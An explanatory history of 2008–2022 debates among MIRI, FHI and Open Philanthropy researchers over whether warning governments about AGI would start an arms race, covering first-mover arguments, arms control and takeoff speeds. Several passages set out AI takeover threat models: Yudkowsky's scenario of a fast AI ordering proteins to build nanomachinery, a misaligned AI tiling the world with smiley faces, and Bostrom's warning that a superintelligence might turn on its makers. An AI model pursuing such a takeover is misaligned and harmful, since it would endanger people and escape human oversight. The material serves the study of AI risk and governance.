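# Origins of the fear that talk of AGI would start a government arms race, 2008–2022

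## What the worry was and who held it

Between 2008 and 2022, a small group of researchers and philanthropists, mostly in Britain and the United States, took seriously the possibility that computers would one day match and then surpass human intelligence. They thought this could go badly enough to end human history. Some of them also feared that if governments believed such a warning, security agencies might seize the research and rival states might rush to build the same technology with too little care.

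Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a human can, so a program that only plays chess does not qualify. Superintelligence is a stage beyond AGI. *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), an interview for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes it as a general intellect much smarter than the best humans in practically every field. One possible route from AGI to superintelligence is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over the work of improving AI systems, each improvement speeds up the next, and ability rises faster than human researchers could have raised it.

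A company six months ahead of its competitors normally has a modest edge, but if an intelligence explosion happens within those six months, the others may never catch up. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let one actor dominate the world. Writers differed on who that actor would be. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Existential risks from artificial intelligence* describes a machine that gains the advantage and threatens humanity if its behaviour is incompatible with human well-being. A state that races for AGI expects to hold the advantage itself. An official who accepts that AGI would be powerful but doubts that it would be hard to control therefore has a reason to hurry.

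Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, a research agenda on how states and firms might handle advanced AI, defined a technology race by its large gains from relative advantage. These gains give competitors strong incentives to give up safety, openness and much else for a better chance of coming first. A race dynamic is competition of this sort among AI developers, in which each cuts safety work for fear that another will finish first. Securitization occurs when officials come to treat a subject as a matter of national security, with secrecy and state control. Either can occur without the other, since a government could classify its AI research with no known rival, and companies can race with no government involved.

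### The worry as a chain

Written out in full, the race worry consists of five claims:

1. Officials notice AGI.
2. They come to believe that it matters.
3. They fund it or take it over.
4. Rival states respond with efforts of their own.
5. Under the pressure of competition, developers cut safety work.

Each of these claims can be false even if the earlier ones are true. Officials can hear about AGI and treat it as just another speculative danger. They can decide that it matters and still leave it to companies, or spend their money on making it safe. A rival may not notice, may lack the means to respond, or may prefer a treaty.

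Even a real race would not necessarily lead to negligence. Dafoe thought it plausible that races become more dangerous as the leader's margin shrinks, but he listed this as a question for research. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the funder Open Philanthropy, expected many people to work on minimising the risks once very powerful AI came close. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, his 2016 case for spending money on the problem, this was part of his reason for thinking a catastrophic accident fairly unlikely, though serious enough to deserve attention.

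Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five claims in the chain has a 70 per cent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold. The whole chain then has about a 17 per cent chance of holding. If each claim has a 90 per cent chance, the figure is about 59 per cent. So a person can find every step in a long chain likely and still think the outcome improbable. Even so, people who weigh outcomes by their size as well as their probability will take a 17 per cent chance of disaster very seriously. But whether to warn a government depends on how much the warning adds to the risk. If a dangerous race has a 25 per cent chance without the warning and 30 per cent with it, the warning raises the risk by five percentage points, and whoever gives it has to weigh that increase against whatever good it does.

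Public alarm can also push a government to act when its officials would rather hold back, as it did after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957. By Dafoe's account, the American intelligence community knew all about Soviet progress, and the Eisenhower administration did not want a space race. It tried to persuade the public that the satellite was not very important. Within months the United States had reoriented its technology policy anyway and created ARPA, the military research agency now known as DARPA. The case is a difficulty both for the view that official attention sets off a race and for the view that discretion towards officials would be enough to prevent one.

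A rival also does not need to see an actual government programme before it starts to worry. In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, Dafoe observed that a state can start to worry merely because it thinks another state regards AI as strategic. The fourth claim can therefore come true even if the third is false.

### Racing and regulation

People in the same circle also feared that attention would bring premature or harmful regulation, a separate worry that is easy to confuse with the fear of an arms race.

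Karnofsky thought that government regulation of AI in 2016 would probably be unhelpful, because it might slow down systems that did much good and posed few risks, or push research underground or abroad. He also thought careless publicity could bring regulation closer by prompting exaggerated press stories, and could turn AI researchers who opposed regulation against any discussion of risk. Elsewhere in his essay, he wrote that institutions "racing" to deploy powerful systems might take too few precautions, but he did not say there that talking to officials would start the racing.

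He wrote that "premature regulation and/or intervention by government agencies is already a live risk". "Intervention" could mean either restricting a technology or commandeering it. A reader who already has the race worry in mind will see it in that sentence, although the surrounding argument concerns regulation.

The distinction matters because the race worry is that governments will speed up AI, while the regulation worry is that they will slow it down, or at least drive it elsewhere. Evidence for one is therefore not evidence for the other, though a person can consistently hold both, since governments differ and change their minds.

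The two worries also call for different remedies. Karnofsky was interested in supporting institutions that would offer credible public analysis of whether and when governments should act, even if they concluded against action for the foreseeable future. That makes sense if the danger is ill-informed regulation, but if the danger is military leaders realizing what AGI could do for them, persuasive public analysis of its importance adds to the problem. Dafoe treated the two separately, placing overreactive regulation under domestic public opinion, and securitization and racing under international security. They overlap in one way, since rules that push research abroad may strengthen a rival and so give the regulating state a motive to race.

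### Three organisations and one circle

Three organisations recur in the history of these ideas. The oldest is the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000, according to EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013. Singularity University had acquired the institute's Singularity Summit the month before, and the institute had agreed to change its name to avoid confusion (MIRI, 2013).

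MIRI was tiny. Its first research workshop, in November 2012, had four participants. MIRI (2013) listed Yudkowsky as its own, two as from Google and one as from the University of California, Berkeley. In MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013), the executive director reported more peer-reviewed publications for 2012 than for all earlier years combined, though the count included papers whose publication had slipped into 2013.

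Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005, with money from the entrepreneur James Martin. The first grant covered a few people for three years, according to Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, counts three salaried researchers besides the director in the early period, including himself. They spent much of their time on the ethics of human enhancement, partly because they needed academic grants to fund their work. AI became a major focus only around 2010, after a chapter on it outgrew the book Bostrom was writing on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a comparable permanent loss). That chapter became his *Superintelligence* (2014). FHI reached about 40 staff before the pandemic and closed in April 2024.

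The third organisation, the Open Philanthropy Project, supplied money. It began as GiveWell Labs, an arm of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky (2014) announced the new name that August in *Open Philanthropy Project (formerly GiveWell Labs)*. GiveWell ran it in partnership with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, until it became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). It has been called Coefficient Giving since November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

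Open Philanthropy made AI risk a major priority in 2016, and its staff preferred the term "transformative AI" to AGI. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Open Philanthropy's Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because the definition is based on effects, a system could meet it without matching humans at everything, and a state could presumably race to build such a system too.

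Little money went to this work at first. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put the annual budgets of MIRI and FHI at about $1 million each. Beyond those, it mentioned only a couple of other new organisations and a $10 million donation by Elon Musk to the Future of Life Institute for grants to researchers. Funding became much larger when Open Philanthropy gave FHI £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, by Sandberg's figures. Its support for MIRI came to more than $14.7 million by July 2022, according to EA Forum.

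The same people also moved between these organisations. Daniel Dewey was a research associate of MIRI before FHI hired him in 2012 to work on technical AI safety. He later worked at the Future of Life Institute, and by the time of his talk *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (Dewey, 2017) he was Open Philanthropy's programme officer in charge of AI risk. In the talk he separated misalignment risks, which concern whether AI systems will reliably do what people want, from strategic risks, which concern how influential actors will react to the rise of advanced AI. The worry about a race is a strategic risk.

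Karnofsky presented Dewey's career as an asset because a funder needed to know the people who had thought longest about a field where good intentions could easily do harm. He also acknowledged the drawback, a risk that Open Philanthropy's thinking was "distorted by being in an 'echo chamber'", but did not consider it fatal. In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he described fairly dramatic shifts in his own views, towards seeing AI risk as important and effective altruism as promising. Most of the organisations concerned with AI risk had ties to the effective altruism movement.

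On the first page of his 2018 agenda, Dafoe thanked about forty people for comments, conversations and related work. They included Bostrom of FHI, Yudkowsky of MIRI, Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, and Dewey, who had by then been connected with all three organizations. In a footnote, Dafoe credited Dewey with the wording of the introduction's list of catastrophic risks. For further reading on races, he pointed to a mathematical model from FHI and a MIRI report on the physicist Leo Szilard. Being thanked doesn't show that someone agreed with Dafoe, and some of the forty may have thought the worry about a race was weak. Still, given these connections, it would be a mistake to count similar fears in documents from MIRI, FHI and Open Philanthropy as three independent judgments.

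### Why silence looked possible

Such a small circle could consider keeping quiet only because almost nobody else was raising the alarm around 2008. Sandberg recalls that most mainstream thinkers did not see AI as progressing very fast, and that FHI was somewhat unusual in thinking it might become transformative in the not-too-distant future. He adds that people once sneered at many of the institute's topics. Even at FHI's 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks, where Yudkowsky spoke, AI was one subject among several. Ough says the "AI winter", a period of stagnation in the field, eased in the early 2010s.

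This evidence concerns experts and commentators, and comes from a participant looking back after the field had become respectable. We can reasonably infer from it that officials also paid little attention to AGI, since a government whose advisers thought human-level AI remote had little reason to plan for it. This lack of attention lasted for some years. Dafoe told Wiblin and Harris a story about a doctoral student and supervisor who met at the Future of Life Institute's 2015 conference in Puerto Rico, without having known that they shared an interest in AI safety. Research on the politics of AI lagged about two years behind work on AI safety.

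Under those conditions the first claim in the chain was not yet true, and a few dozen people could think that whether it became true was partly up to them. This made it appealing not to raise AGI with governments, which grew into an informal habit. But the silence was never complete. Sandberg describes FHI's ethos as favouring outreach to policymakers, entrepreneurs and the public, and says its sponsors at Oxford wanted policy-relevant research. In January 2011 FHI held its first conference explicitly focused on AI. Demis Hassabis of the recently founded DeepMind gave a talk, and an early manuscript of *Superintelligence* circulated among the guests.

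## MIRI on why states would want the first AGI, 2008–2013

A government has reason to hurry towards AGI only if coming first is worth much more than coming second. The institute that became MIRI argued for years that it would be, although the winner in its best-known argument was a machine, not a country. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues traced the idea of an intelligence explosion to a 1965 proposal by the statistician I. J. Good, and said the institute aimed to reduce the risk of such an explosion causing a catastrophe.

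A state would care most about AGI's effect on research. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) summarised a claim several researchers had made, that sometime this century AI programs will be able to replace people in almost every field and technological progress as a whole will speed up greatly. Rivals can study a better fighter aircraft and eventually copy it, but a country whose machines did research faster than anyone else's would pull ahead in aircraft, codebreaking and medicine at once, and also in designing the next machines.

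### What the first machine could do

Yudkowsky (2006) described an extreme version of this advantage in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter he drafted in August 2006. Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) published it in their collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*.

Yudkowsky imagined an AI that thinks a million times faster than a person and works out how to predict protein folding. It has proteins made to order, receives them by courier, and uses them to start building machinery that can assemble things atom by atom. The process takes about a week, or some 19,500 years of thinking time for the AI. Yudkowsky said that he had made the scenario up, and that a mind with that long to think might find a better route. His point was that a fast intelligence would look for some way to change the physical world quickly and on a large scale, and would try another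 if one was blocked.

An AI with such means would not need robot armies or blackmail. If its goals took no account of people, it would use the matter they are made of for something else. With the right goals, it could solve any problem that can be solved by creative thinking or moving atoms. Yudkowsky called such an AI "Friendly" and thought building one required a design whose goals would stay the same while it repeatedly rewrote itself.

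A defence ministry could read all this as the specification of a weapon. But Yudkowsky assumed such extreme power partly for engineering reasons. He recommended that designers treat absolute power as a conservative assumption, because if an AI would harm people given unlimited power, its design is wrong whether or not it ever gets that power. Similarly, an engineer can design a bridge to hold a thousand tonnes without expecting it to carry that much. Still, he also thought that sharp jumps in intelligence were likely, so reading the assumption as a forecast would not have been very far from his opinion.

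He called the underlying idea the first-mover effect. It holds if the future depends mainly on the makeup of the first mind to cross a key threshold, such as self-sustaining self-improvement. His example was humans, who differ only slightly from chimpanzees but reached speech, technology and abstract thought a little earlier and ended up with all the technology.

In Yudkowsky's chapter, the advantage belongs to the AI itself, and its owner benefits only if the AI does what the owner wants. The chapter therefore gives a state a motive to be first only if the state ignores the risk that the AI won't obey. Bostrom's later term, "decisive strategic advantage", made it easier to imagine a government as the first mover.

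### Everyone, most people or a few

Yudkowsky sorted strategies for reducing a risk by how many people must cooperate. A unanimous strategy fails if a single group defects. A majoritarian strategy needs most people but can survive some defectors. A local strategy needs only one group with enough talent and money for a particular task. He classed speeding up a desirable technology as a local strategy and slowing down a dangerous one as a difficult majoritarian one. Halting a technology altogether tended to require unanimity, which he considered impossible.

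He was pessimistic about majoritarian strategies. In his view, someone has to build a movement, make it a recognised force in public policy and defeat the opposing factions, which takes decades and a good deal of luck. History books make success look more likely than it is because they mostly leave out the movements that failed. He wrote that raising a hundred million dollars is hard, but vastly easier than achieving global political change.

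He thought that which strategy could work depended on facts about AI outside anyone's control. If no single AI could do catastrophic damage on its own, it might be enough for most AIs to be Friendly. Legislation could then help, for instance by making researchers publish their plans for Friendliness or by penalising those whose systems did harm. He discussed governments as lawmakers and considered them slow to act.

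If the first-mover effect holds, a law that most people obey is not enough. Someone has to build a Friendly AI on the first try, before anyone else builds an AI to a lower standard. Yudkowsky called this the difficult local scenario, and it was the one he planned for. He also described a hopeless case, in which any AI might be deadly and none is strong enough to stop people from building more. He compared this case to dealing cards from a deck until the ace of clubs turns up.

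He leaned towards the local strategy because he thought a plan made for slow progress would fail completely if there were a sharp jump, but a plan made for a sharp jump would still be useful if progress turned out to be slow. In that case, the technical work would already be done, and the people who did it could switch to persuading the majority. He thought sharp jumps were the most likely possibility but declined to give narrow confidence intervals.

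His own account reveals a problem with the plan to switch. If a majoritarian strategy takes decades, people who discover late that they need one may not have time for it, because nobody was building the movement while they did technical work. The asymmetry he described is therefore smaller than he suggested, unless some people work on each strategy from the start.

The local strategy also does not exclude governments. If the goal is for one group to build a safe AI before anyone builds an unsafe one, that group could in principle be a government laboratory. The American government ran the Manhattan Project, which concentrated talent and money on building the first atomic bomb. The local strategy, which MIRI preferred, also involves a race even if no state takes part, because whoever follows it has to finish before less careful competitors do.

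Yudkowsky had little confidence in the larger groups he would have needed for a majority. In the text that Bostrom and Cirkovic published, he wrote that AI researchers in 2007 did not see Friendly AI as part of their problem, because they were unaware that anything was missing rather than because they had rejected the idea. He made an exception for a widely used textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, which mentioned Good's intelligence explosion and called for further research. He also doubted states. The United States and the Soviet Union had avoided nuclear war for decades, but with close calls such as the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, and he thought that a species hoping to survive for a very long time would have to reduce each such risk to nearly zero. He thought human institutions were rarely that competent.

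That is a judgment about how well institutions handle a danger once they know about it. Someone can fully agree with it and have no view on whether telling institutions about the danger makes it worse.

### Racing, agreeing and checking

In *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (2009), Carl Shulman, another researcher at the institute, considered whether states could control intelligent machines, rather than whether researchers should hide the technology from them. Several authors wanted regulation to slow the development of these machines, to allow more time to make them safe and broadly beneficial. Some believers in a coming intelligence explosion replied that regulation would fail because jurisdictions compete with one another, and they pointed to failures to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Shulman set out to discuss how intelligent software differs from the nuclear case.

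The first-mover effect weakens the comparison with nuclear weapons. Efforts to control nuclear weapons failed to stop them spreading to several countries, but deterrence had time to develop between those countries. If the first AGI settles the outcome within weeks, no balance of power can develop afterwards. Each state would then have a stronger motive than it has with nuclear weapons both to want an agreement and to cheat on it.

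A hypothetical race between two states shows how the two motives compare. Each state has an even chance of finishing first, and the winner has a 40 per cent chance of losing control of its AGI, which would ruin both countries. Each state therefore has a 30 per cent chance of dominating the other, a 30 per cent chance of being dominated, and a 40 per cent chance of ruin. Most governments would prefer almost any reliable agreement to those odds.

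Now suppose the officials on one side believe that the chance of losing control is only 2 per cent. They see a 49 per cent chance of winning and the same chance of losing to the other side. They still have good reason to want an agreement, because being dominated would be terrible even if the machine worked perfectly. But if they also think they have a 90 per cent chance of finishing first, they see an 88 per cent chance of victory and have much less reason to sign anything. The state hardest to bring into an agreement is therefore the one that thinks it is leading and does not believe in the danger. A warning could make an agreement more likely if it convinced officials that AGI was both powerful and dangerous, but it would make matters worse if it convinced them only that AGI was powerful.

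Even two states that want a ban have to be able to check on each other. This is easier with atomic bombs, which require uranium or plutonium made in large and distinctive facilities, than with software, which can be copied in seconds and run in a building full of computers that could be doing many other things. If one hidden project is enough to win, inspectors have to find all of them. If there are five secret projects and inspectors have an independent 90 per cent chance of finding each one, they have about a 59 per cent chance of finding all five. In Yudkowsky's terms, such a ban is a unanimous strategy, because a single violator could defeat it however many governments sign.

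In his 2013 post *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, Brian Tomasik cites Shulman's paper when he predicts that better government surveillance will make it harder for private AI developers to stay hidden. The same surveillance could let states verify an arms control treaty or find a laboratory worth seizing, so people who hope for arms control will see it differently from people who fear governments.

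People around MIRI discussed the options in public. *AI Risk and Opportunity*, a series of strategy posts on the forum LessWrong, listed raising awareness of safety concerns, forming a team to build Friendly AI, finding ways to confine an AGI, and trying to influence the order in which technologies arrive. Shulman also contributed to the mathematical model of a race between AI teams that MIRI announced as an FHI technical report.

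### Why MIRI chose technical work

By 2013, MIRI had shifted from studying strategy towards mathematics. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014) is the transcript of a long meeting in October 2013 at which outsiders pressed MIRI to explain the change. Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director, spoke for the institute. The outsiders were Karnofsky, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Karnofsky began by admitting that the three of them often talked about how bad MIRI's strategy was without really knowing what it was.

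Yudkowsky's explanation was that civilisation was not dealing with the problem of making AI Friendly and he did not expect that to change, so MIRI's mission was to "just go do it". He had never had much hope of going to an AGI project thirty years later, when it was about to destroy the world, and handing over results that would make its system safe. He thought the builders needed to have worked with that level of concern for safety from the beginning.

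Muehlhauser, who had changed his mind in favour of technical work at the start of 2013, had more varied reasons. He agreed that no one else would make the technical progress. He also expected that some strategic questions could be answered only by people trying to solve the technical problem, that mathematics attracted more brilliant people than strategy did, and that academics took mathematics more seriously. By then, other groups, including FHI, were doing the strategic research and community-building that had once occupied MIRI.

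Most of the argument that followed was about whether safety had to be built in from the start. Yudkowsky described an AI that has made people happy 10,000 times, but could only do so by making them smile. Its programmers conclude that it works. Then it becomes powerful enough to produce smiles directly and covers everything in smiley faces, and nobody is happy. The AI pursued the same goal throughout, but the programmers had misunderstood it. Steinhardt and Amodei thought that an AI with so crude a goal would be strange and badly made, and unlikely to have become powerful. Yudkowsky answered that working is necessary but not sufficient for a system to be safe.

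If he was right, a government that took over a nearly finished project would inherit its faults, and could not remove them by putting more careful people in charge. Steinhardt saw more room for late correction, because he thought that the more technical safety research people did in advance, the later they could apply it. Building safety in from the start needed the least technical work but much more outreach, because someone would have to convince the builders early. By that reasoning, MIRI's own position on design supported doing more outreach.

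Participants in the meeting raised competition repeatedly, but did not tie it to states. Yudkowsky estimated that an AI with no goals of its own would take fifty years longer to develop than Friendly AI. Muehlhauser responded that there were many safer and slower approaches if one could persuade the whole world to stop building AI. Amodei took this to mean that the slow approach was possible, but something else would happen earlier.

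There was also a case for secrecy. Muehlhauser said that one real disagreement was whether most of the problem could be tackled in public or needed better information security, "because you can use FAI knowledge to build AGI and somebody will do that" (FAI is Friendly AI). Yudkowsky added that only about a tenth of the work concerned goals, and the rest concerned building the AI to an unusually rigorous standard. Publishing that work would therefore reveal much of how to build AGI. They feared that anybody might use it, including a state, but did not single states out.

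### Governments in the 2013 conversation

Late in the meeting, Karnofsky raised government involvement as a source of hope. He said that people had in the past recognised a technology as dangerous and agreed not to do certain things with it until they were ready, and that in many of those cases the government had taken control of the technology. People who worry about an arms race see government control as a step towards disaster, but Yudkowsky did not object. He answered "Yeah" and went on to talk about whether other people were capable of working on Friendly AI.

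His next example was the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence agency. Yudkowsky said that if it turned out tomorrow that the NSA had been running a large Friendly AI project and was far ahead of MIRI, this would disprove his observation that, bizarrely, nobody was working on the problem. He later said that he wanted to be ready for such news. He expressed no alarm that a spy agency might have been working on such a project for ten years, but he had specified a Friendly AI project and might have reacted differently to one that was careless about safety.

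Yudkowsky then recalled how Leo Szilard tried to get people to take the nuclear chain reaction seriously, which led to Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt. Roosevelt paid attention, but Yudkowsky thought this would not happen today. Amodei countered with the example of George Church, a geneticist who had written to President Obama and got $100 million, but Amodei conceded when asked that it had taken more than one letter. Karnofsky thought it was not hard to get powerful people's support once one could say that a technology had military or national security implications and needed care.

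Yudkowsky's reply comes closest in the conversation to the worry about an arms race. He could imagine recognised leaders of AI research making a fuss about needing AI to fight terrorists, and getting a $100 million project out of it. He was less sure that anyone could explain Friendly AI to politicians. If he was right, officials would understand the offer of power more readily than the warning attached to it, and trying to warn them could lead them to fund a faster programme. But he did not draw that conclusion. He was explaining why he expected an approach to governments to fail, and Karnofsky told him he strongly disagreed.

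The two sides discussed some evidence but did not settle the matter. Yudkowsky ranked dangers from easiest to hardest for people to understand: asteroids, global warming, engineered viruses, nanotechnology and AI. He thought officials could understand dangers up to biotechnology, but not nanotechnology or anything harder. Amodei recalled that DARPA had once declined to fund synthetic biology because of safety concerns, and said the officials involved had been more worried than he thought justified. Yudkowsky accepted that there might be some such people, perhaps one on a committee, but still thought that AI was "just beyond them". He said much of his strategy came from watching the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology group, try to engage academics and fail.

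Nobody in the transcript gives fear of states as a reason for MIRI's choice of technical work. One conversation cannot show what people thought in private, and MIRI's side was talking to critics for publication. Yet the speakers discussed the Manhattan Project, government control of technology, military implications and a secret NSA programme, and it would be odd for nobody to mention fear of states during any of these discussions if it was driving MIRI's strategy. The reasons they gave for the technical work would have applied equally if they had believed every government was harmless and merely slow to understand.

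Karnofsky proposed that somebody look for historical examples of dangerous technologies that people had developed in the open, and find out how those had gone. He hypothesised that serious attention and cooperation usually followed once people recognised a technology as dangerous.

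## Bostrom on how a government might notice and take over an AGI project

Karnofsky hypothesised in 2013 that people usually start to cooperate over a technology once they recognise it as dangerous. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, expected the security services to get involved as well. He thought a government would probably try to nationalise any project on its territory that it believed was close to a takeoff, his word for the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence. A powerful state might also try to acquire foreign projects, by means ranging from espionage and bribery to kidnapping and military conquest, and might destroy those it could not acquire.

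A government takeover depends on officials noticing the project in time. In 2014 Bostrom saw little sign that intelligence agencies were looking hard for promising AI projects, though he conceded in a note that they might be doing so secretly. He attributed their apparent lack of interest to the widespread view that superintelligence was far off. He thought that once it became "a common belief among prestigious scientists" that superintelligence had a substantial chance of arriving soon, the major agencies would probably start watching the people who did relevant research. A government could then promptly nationalise any project that made enough progress. If political elites also took the risk seriously, they might regulate or outlaw civilian work in sensitive areas.

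In Bostrom's account, a change in scientific opinion would draw the agencies' attention to AGI, and he did not suggest that they needed a campaigner to tell them about it. If he was right, silence meant to prevent an arms race would delay official attention only as long as it also delayed that change in opinion. A few dozen people keeping quiet could not stop computer scientists from noticing that their own programs were getting better. Anyone who persuaded eminent scientists that AGI was near would also help alert governments, even without writing to one.

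Bostrom's own example shows that scientific opinion and campaigning can overlap. Szilard persuaded the physicist Eugene Wigner to persuade Einstein to sign the letter to Roosevelt. The letter got read because of Einstein's prestige, which a small group of physicists had deliberately set out to use.

### Speed, size and recognition

Whether a government could act on what it learned depends first on how long the takeoff lasts, and Bostrom distinguished three cases. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, so the news gets out and countries that fear an arms race have time to negotiate treaties. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, and may be over before anyone outside the project notices. A state could stop it only by intervening beforehand, on a guess that the project was close to takeoff. A moderate takeoff lasts months or years, which is short enough for a small group to keep it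 secret but long enough for a government already watching the project to seize it or shut it down.

Bostrom thought a slow takeoff improbable, and explained why with a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of design effort that goes into a system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement. In one of Bostrom's illustrations, a constant outside effort *c* doubles the system's capability *I* every 18 months, and recalcitrance falls as 1/*I*. At a point he called the crossover, the system contributes as much to its own improvement as everyone else does. From then on, capability grows at the rate (*c* + *I*) × *I*, because the system adds its own growing design effort to the outside effort. The next doubling takes 7.5 months, and capability rises a thousandfold within 17.9 months. He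 stressed that many other curves were possible.

By Bostrom's definitions, a thousandfold rise over 18 months is a moderate takeoff, which would give a government some time to act, but perhaps not enough if it still had to be convinced. Einstein signed the letter to Roosevelt in August 1939, and the American army did not set up the Manhattan Project until the summer of 1942. A government that took as long to act on AGI would do so after the rise was over.

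The size of a project also affects how easily a government could notice it. Bostrom could not rule out a small team, or even a lone hacker, making the last breakthrough, especially if most of the earlier work was public. He compared AI with whole brain emulation, which means scanning a human brain in enough detail to run it as software. Emulation would need expensive machinery that inspectors could find, but he thought AI research needed only a personal computer, and some of it only pen and paper. That comparison is dated because leading AI systems now depend on large numbers of specialised chips, which officials can track.

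Even if a project had no conspicuous machinery, Bostrom expected its researchers to be fairly easy to find. People with a long-standing interest in AGI publish papers, speak at conferences, post on forums and write to one another. An agency that only wants to track the leading project can watch a handful of well-funded ones. Preventing all unauthorised work is much harder, because many small groups can make some progress. A secret project could also pose as an ordinary software company, and only someone who read its code carefully would discover its purpose. Few people have the skill, so an agency could check only a few suspects.

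A government could also take control of an AI company's project without replacing any of its programmers. Bostrom distinguished the group that builds a system from the group that decides whether, how and when to build it. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, most of them construction workers or building operators. Its scientists answered to the military, which answered to the government.

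A government would still have to recognise the project's importance, and Bostrom was much less sure that it would than his line about prompt nationalisation suggests. He thought that some breakthroughs in AI may come without warning, and that bureaucracies can be too clumsy or rigid to grasp what is obvious to outsiders. The subject might become a religious or political taboo, or gain a reputation for charlatanry that keeps respected scientists away. Companies might lobby against talk of danger in a profitable business, and academics might close ranks against colleagues who raised it. He added in a note that researchers may enjoy a little public alarm while it draws attention to their work, then change their position when it threatens their funding.

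Bostrom concluded that a total intelligence failure was possible, particularly if the breakthrough came before the issue was prominent. Even agencies that judged the situation correctly might not persuade their political leaders. Roosevelt and Truman both remained sceptical of the atomic bomb after the project had reached full scale. Bostrom also warned that the bomb was a wartime project. Many of its scientists said they had joined out of fear that Germany would build one first, and a government might find it hard to run such an intensive and secret project in peacetime.

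### The case for a decisive lead

An official who recognises AGI has to decide how much it matters to be first. Bostrom says this depends on how long the takeoff lasts compared with how far apart the competitors are. If the takeoff is fast, the first project will almost certainly finish it before the second starts its own. Several projects will probably go through a slow takeoff at the same time, with none far enough ahead to dominate. A moderate takeoff could produce either outcome.

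To see how far apart competitors usually are, Bostrom looked at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union both considered strategically important.

| Technology | First | Second | Approximate gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States | Soviet Union | 49 |
| Fusion bomb | United States | Soviet Union | 36 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union | United States | 4 |
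| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union | United States | 1 |
| Intercontinental missile | United States | Soviet Union | 4 |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States | Soviet Union | 60 |

The figures depend on what counts as catching up. The Soviet Union tested a bomb with some fusion reactions in 1953, but Bostrom dated its first true fusion bomb to 1955. In many of these cases, espionage or published information helped the laggard. Seeing that something can be done also helps, and the fear of falling behind makes people work harder.

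Bostrom gave an example in which a lead of a few months is enough for one project to stop its rival. Each project needs a year to get from human level to strong superintelligence, nine months to reach the crossover and three more to finish. One starts six months ahead, so it finishes three months before the other reaches the crossover and can use its new abilities to shut the other down. On the same assumptions, any lead of more than three months lets the leader finish before the follower reaches the crossover. Five of the six historical gaps were longer than that, all but the one in human spaceflight.

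States have also kept much longer monopolies. China kept silk production to itself for more than two thousand years, on pain of death for anyone who revealed the technique, and Europeans mastered porcelain about a thousand years after the Chinese. Knowledge travels faster now, as Bostrom pointed out, so these cases are of little use for predicting what would happen with AI. Cryptography may be a better guide, because a new method needs no factory. A state can evidently keep a mathematical discovery secret for years. British government cryptographers knew two of the central ideas of public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate securely, from the early 1970s and kept them secret, but academics found the ideas independently and published them in 1976 and 1978.

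A leading project can try to stay ahead by preventing leaks or sabotaging its rivals. Rivals normally narrow its lead by copying it, but if they fall too far behind, they may no longer be able to learn from it. Bostrom thought an AI could keep secrets more easily than a human organisation, since it has no disgruntled employees for a competitor to bribe. But software is easy to steal, and a spy could carry an early version of a self-improving AI out of the building on a memory stick.

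A government that wins the race for a technology does not necessarily use its lead. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and Bostrom thought it might have had, or been able to get, a decisive military advantage. Prominent intellectuals, including Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann, favoured threatening or launching a first strike. The American government instead proposed the Baruch plan in 1946, offering to give up its monopoly and put nuclear technology under the control of an international agency. Stalin refused because he saw that other countries could outvote the Soviet Union and its allies, and an arms race followed.

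Bostrom listed several reasons why people in that position hold back. They dislike risking everything they have, they follow moral rules, they are unsure what will happen, and the members of a conspiracy have to worry about one another. War is also extremely expensive, but he expected a large enough technological lead to make it less so. A country that could disarm every other country at the press of a button, without killing anyone, would find a first strike far more tempting than the United States did in the 1940s.

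This makes AGI a security matter. Even an official who has no wish to rule the world has to consider what a rival would do with such a lead. Bostrom passed on a report by the philosopher David Chalmers that cadets and staff at West Point, the American military academy, broadly agreed that their government would not restrain AI research, even in the face of possible catastrophe, for fear that another power would get a decisive advantage. The report is anecdotal and the cadets and staff did not set AI policy, but they evidently understood the danger and reached the conclusion that people worried about a race would expect.

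They may have been wrong about who would hold the advantage. Bostrom thought the project controlling the first superintelligence would probably have a decisive lead over the rest of the world. But like Yudkowsky, he warned that the machine itself would hold the more immediate power and might turn against its makers.

### Racing and working together

Bostrom argued that a project with no competitors can still behave as if it were in a race if it fears being overtaken. The Allies built the atomic bomb as quickly as they did partly because they wrongly believed Germany might be close to having one. Bostrom expected at least a mild race for superintelligence, and possibly a severe one. He used a simple mathematical model to support his view that the severity depends, among other things, on how close the competitors are, how many there are and how far they share the same aims.

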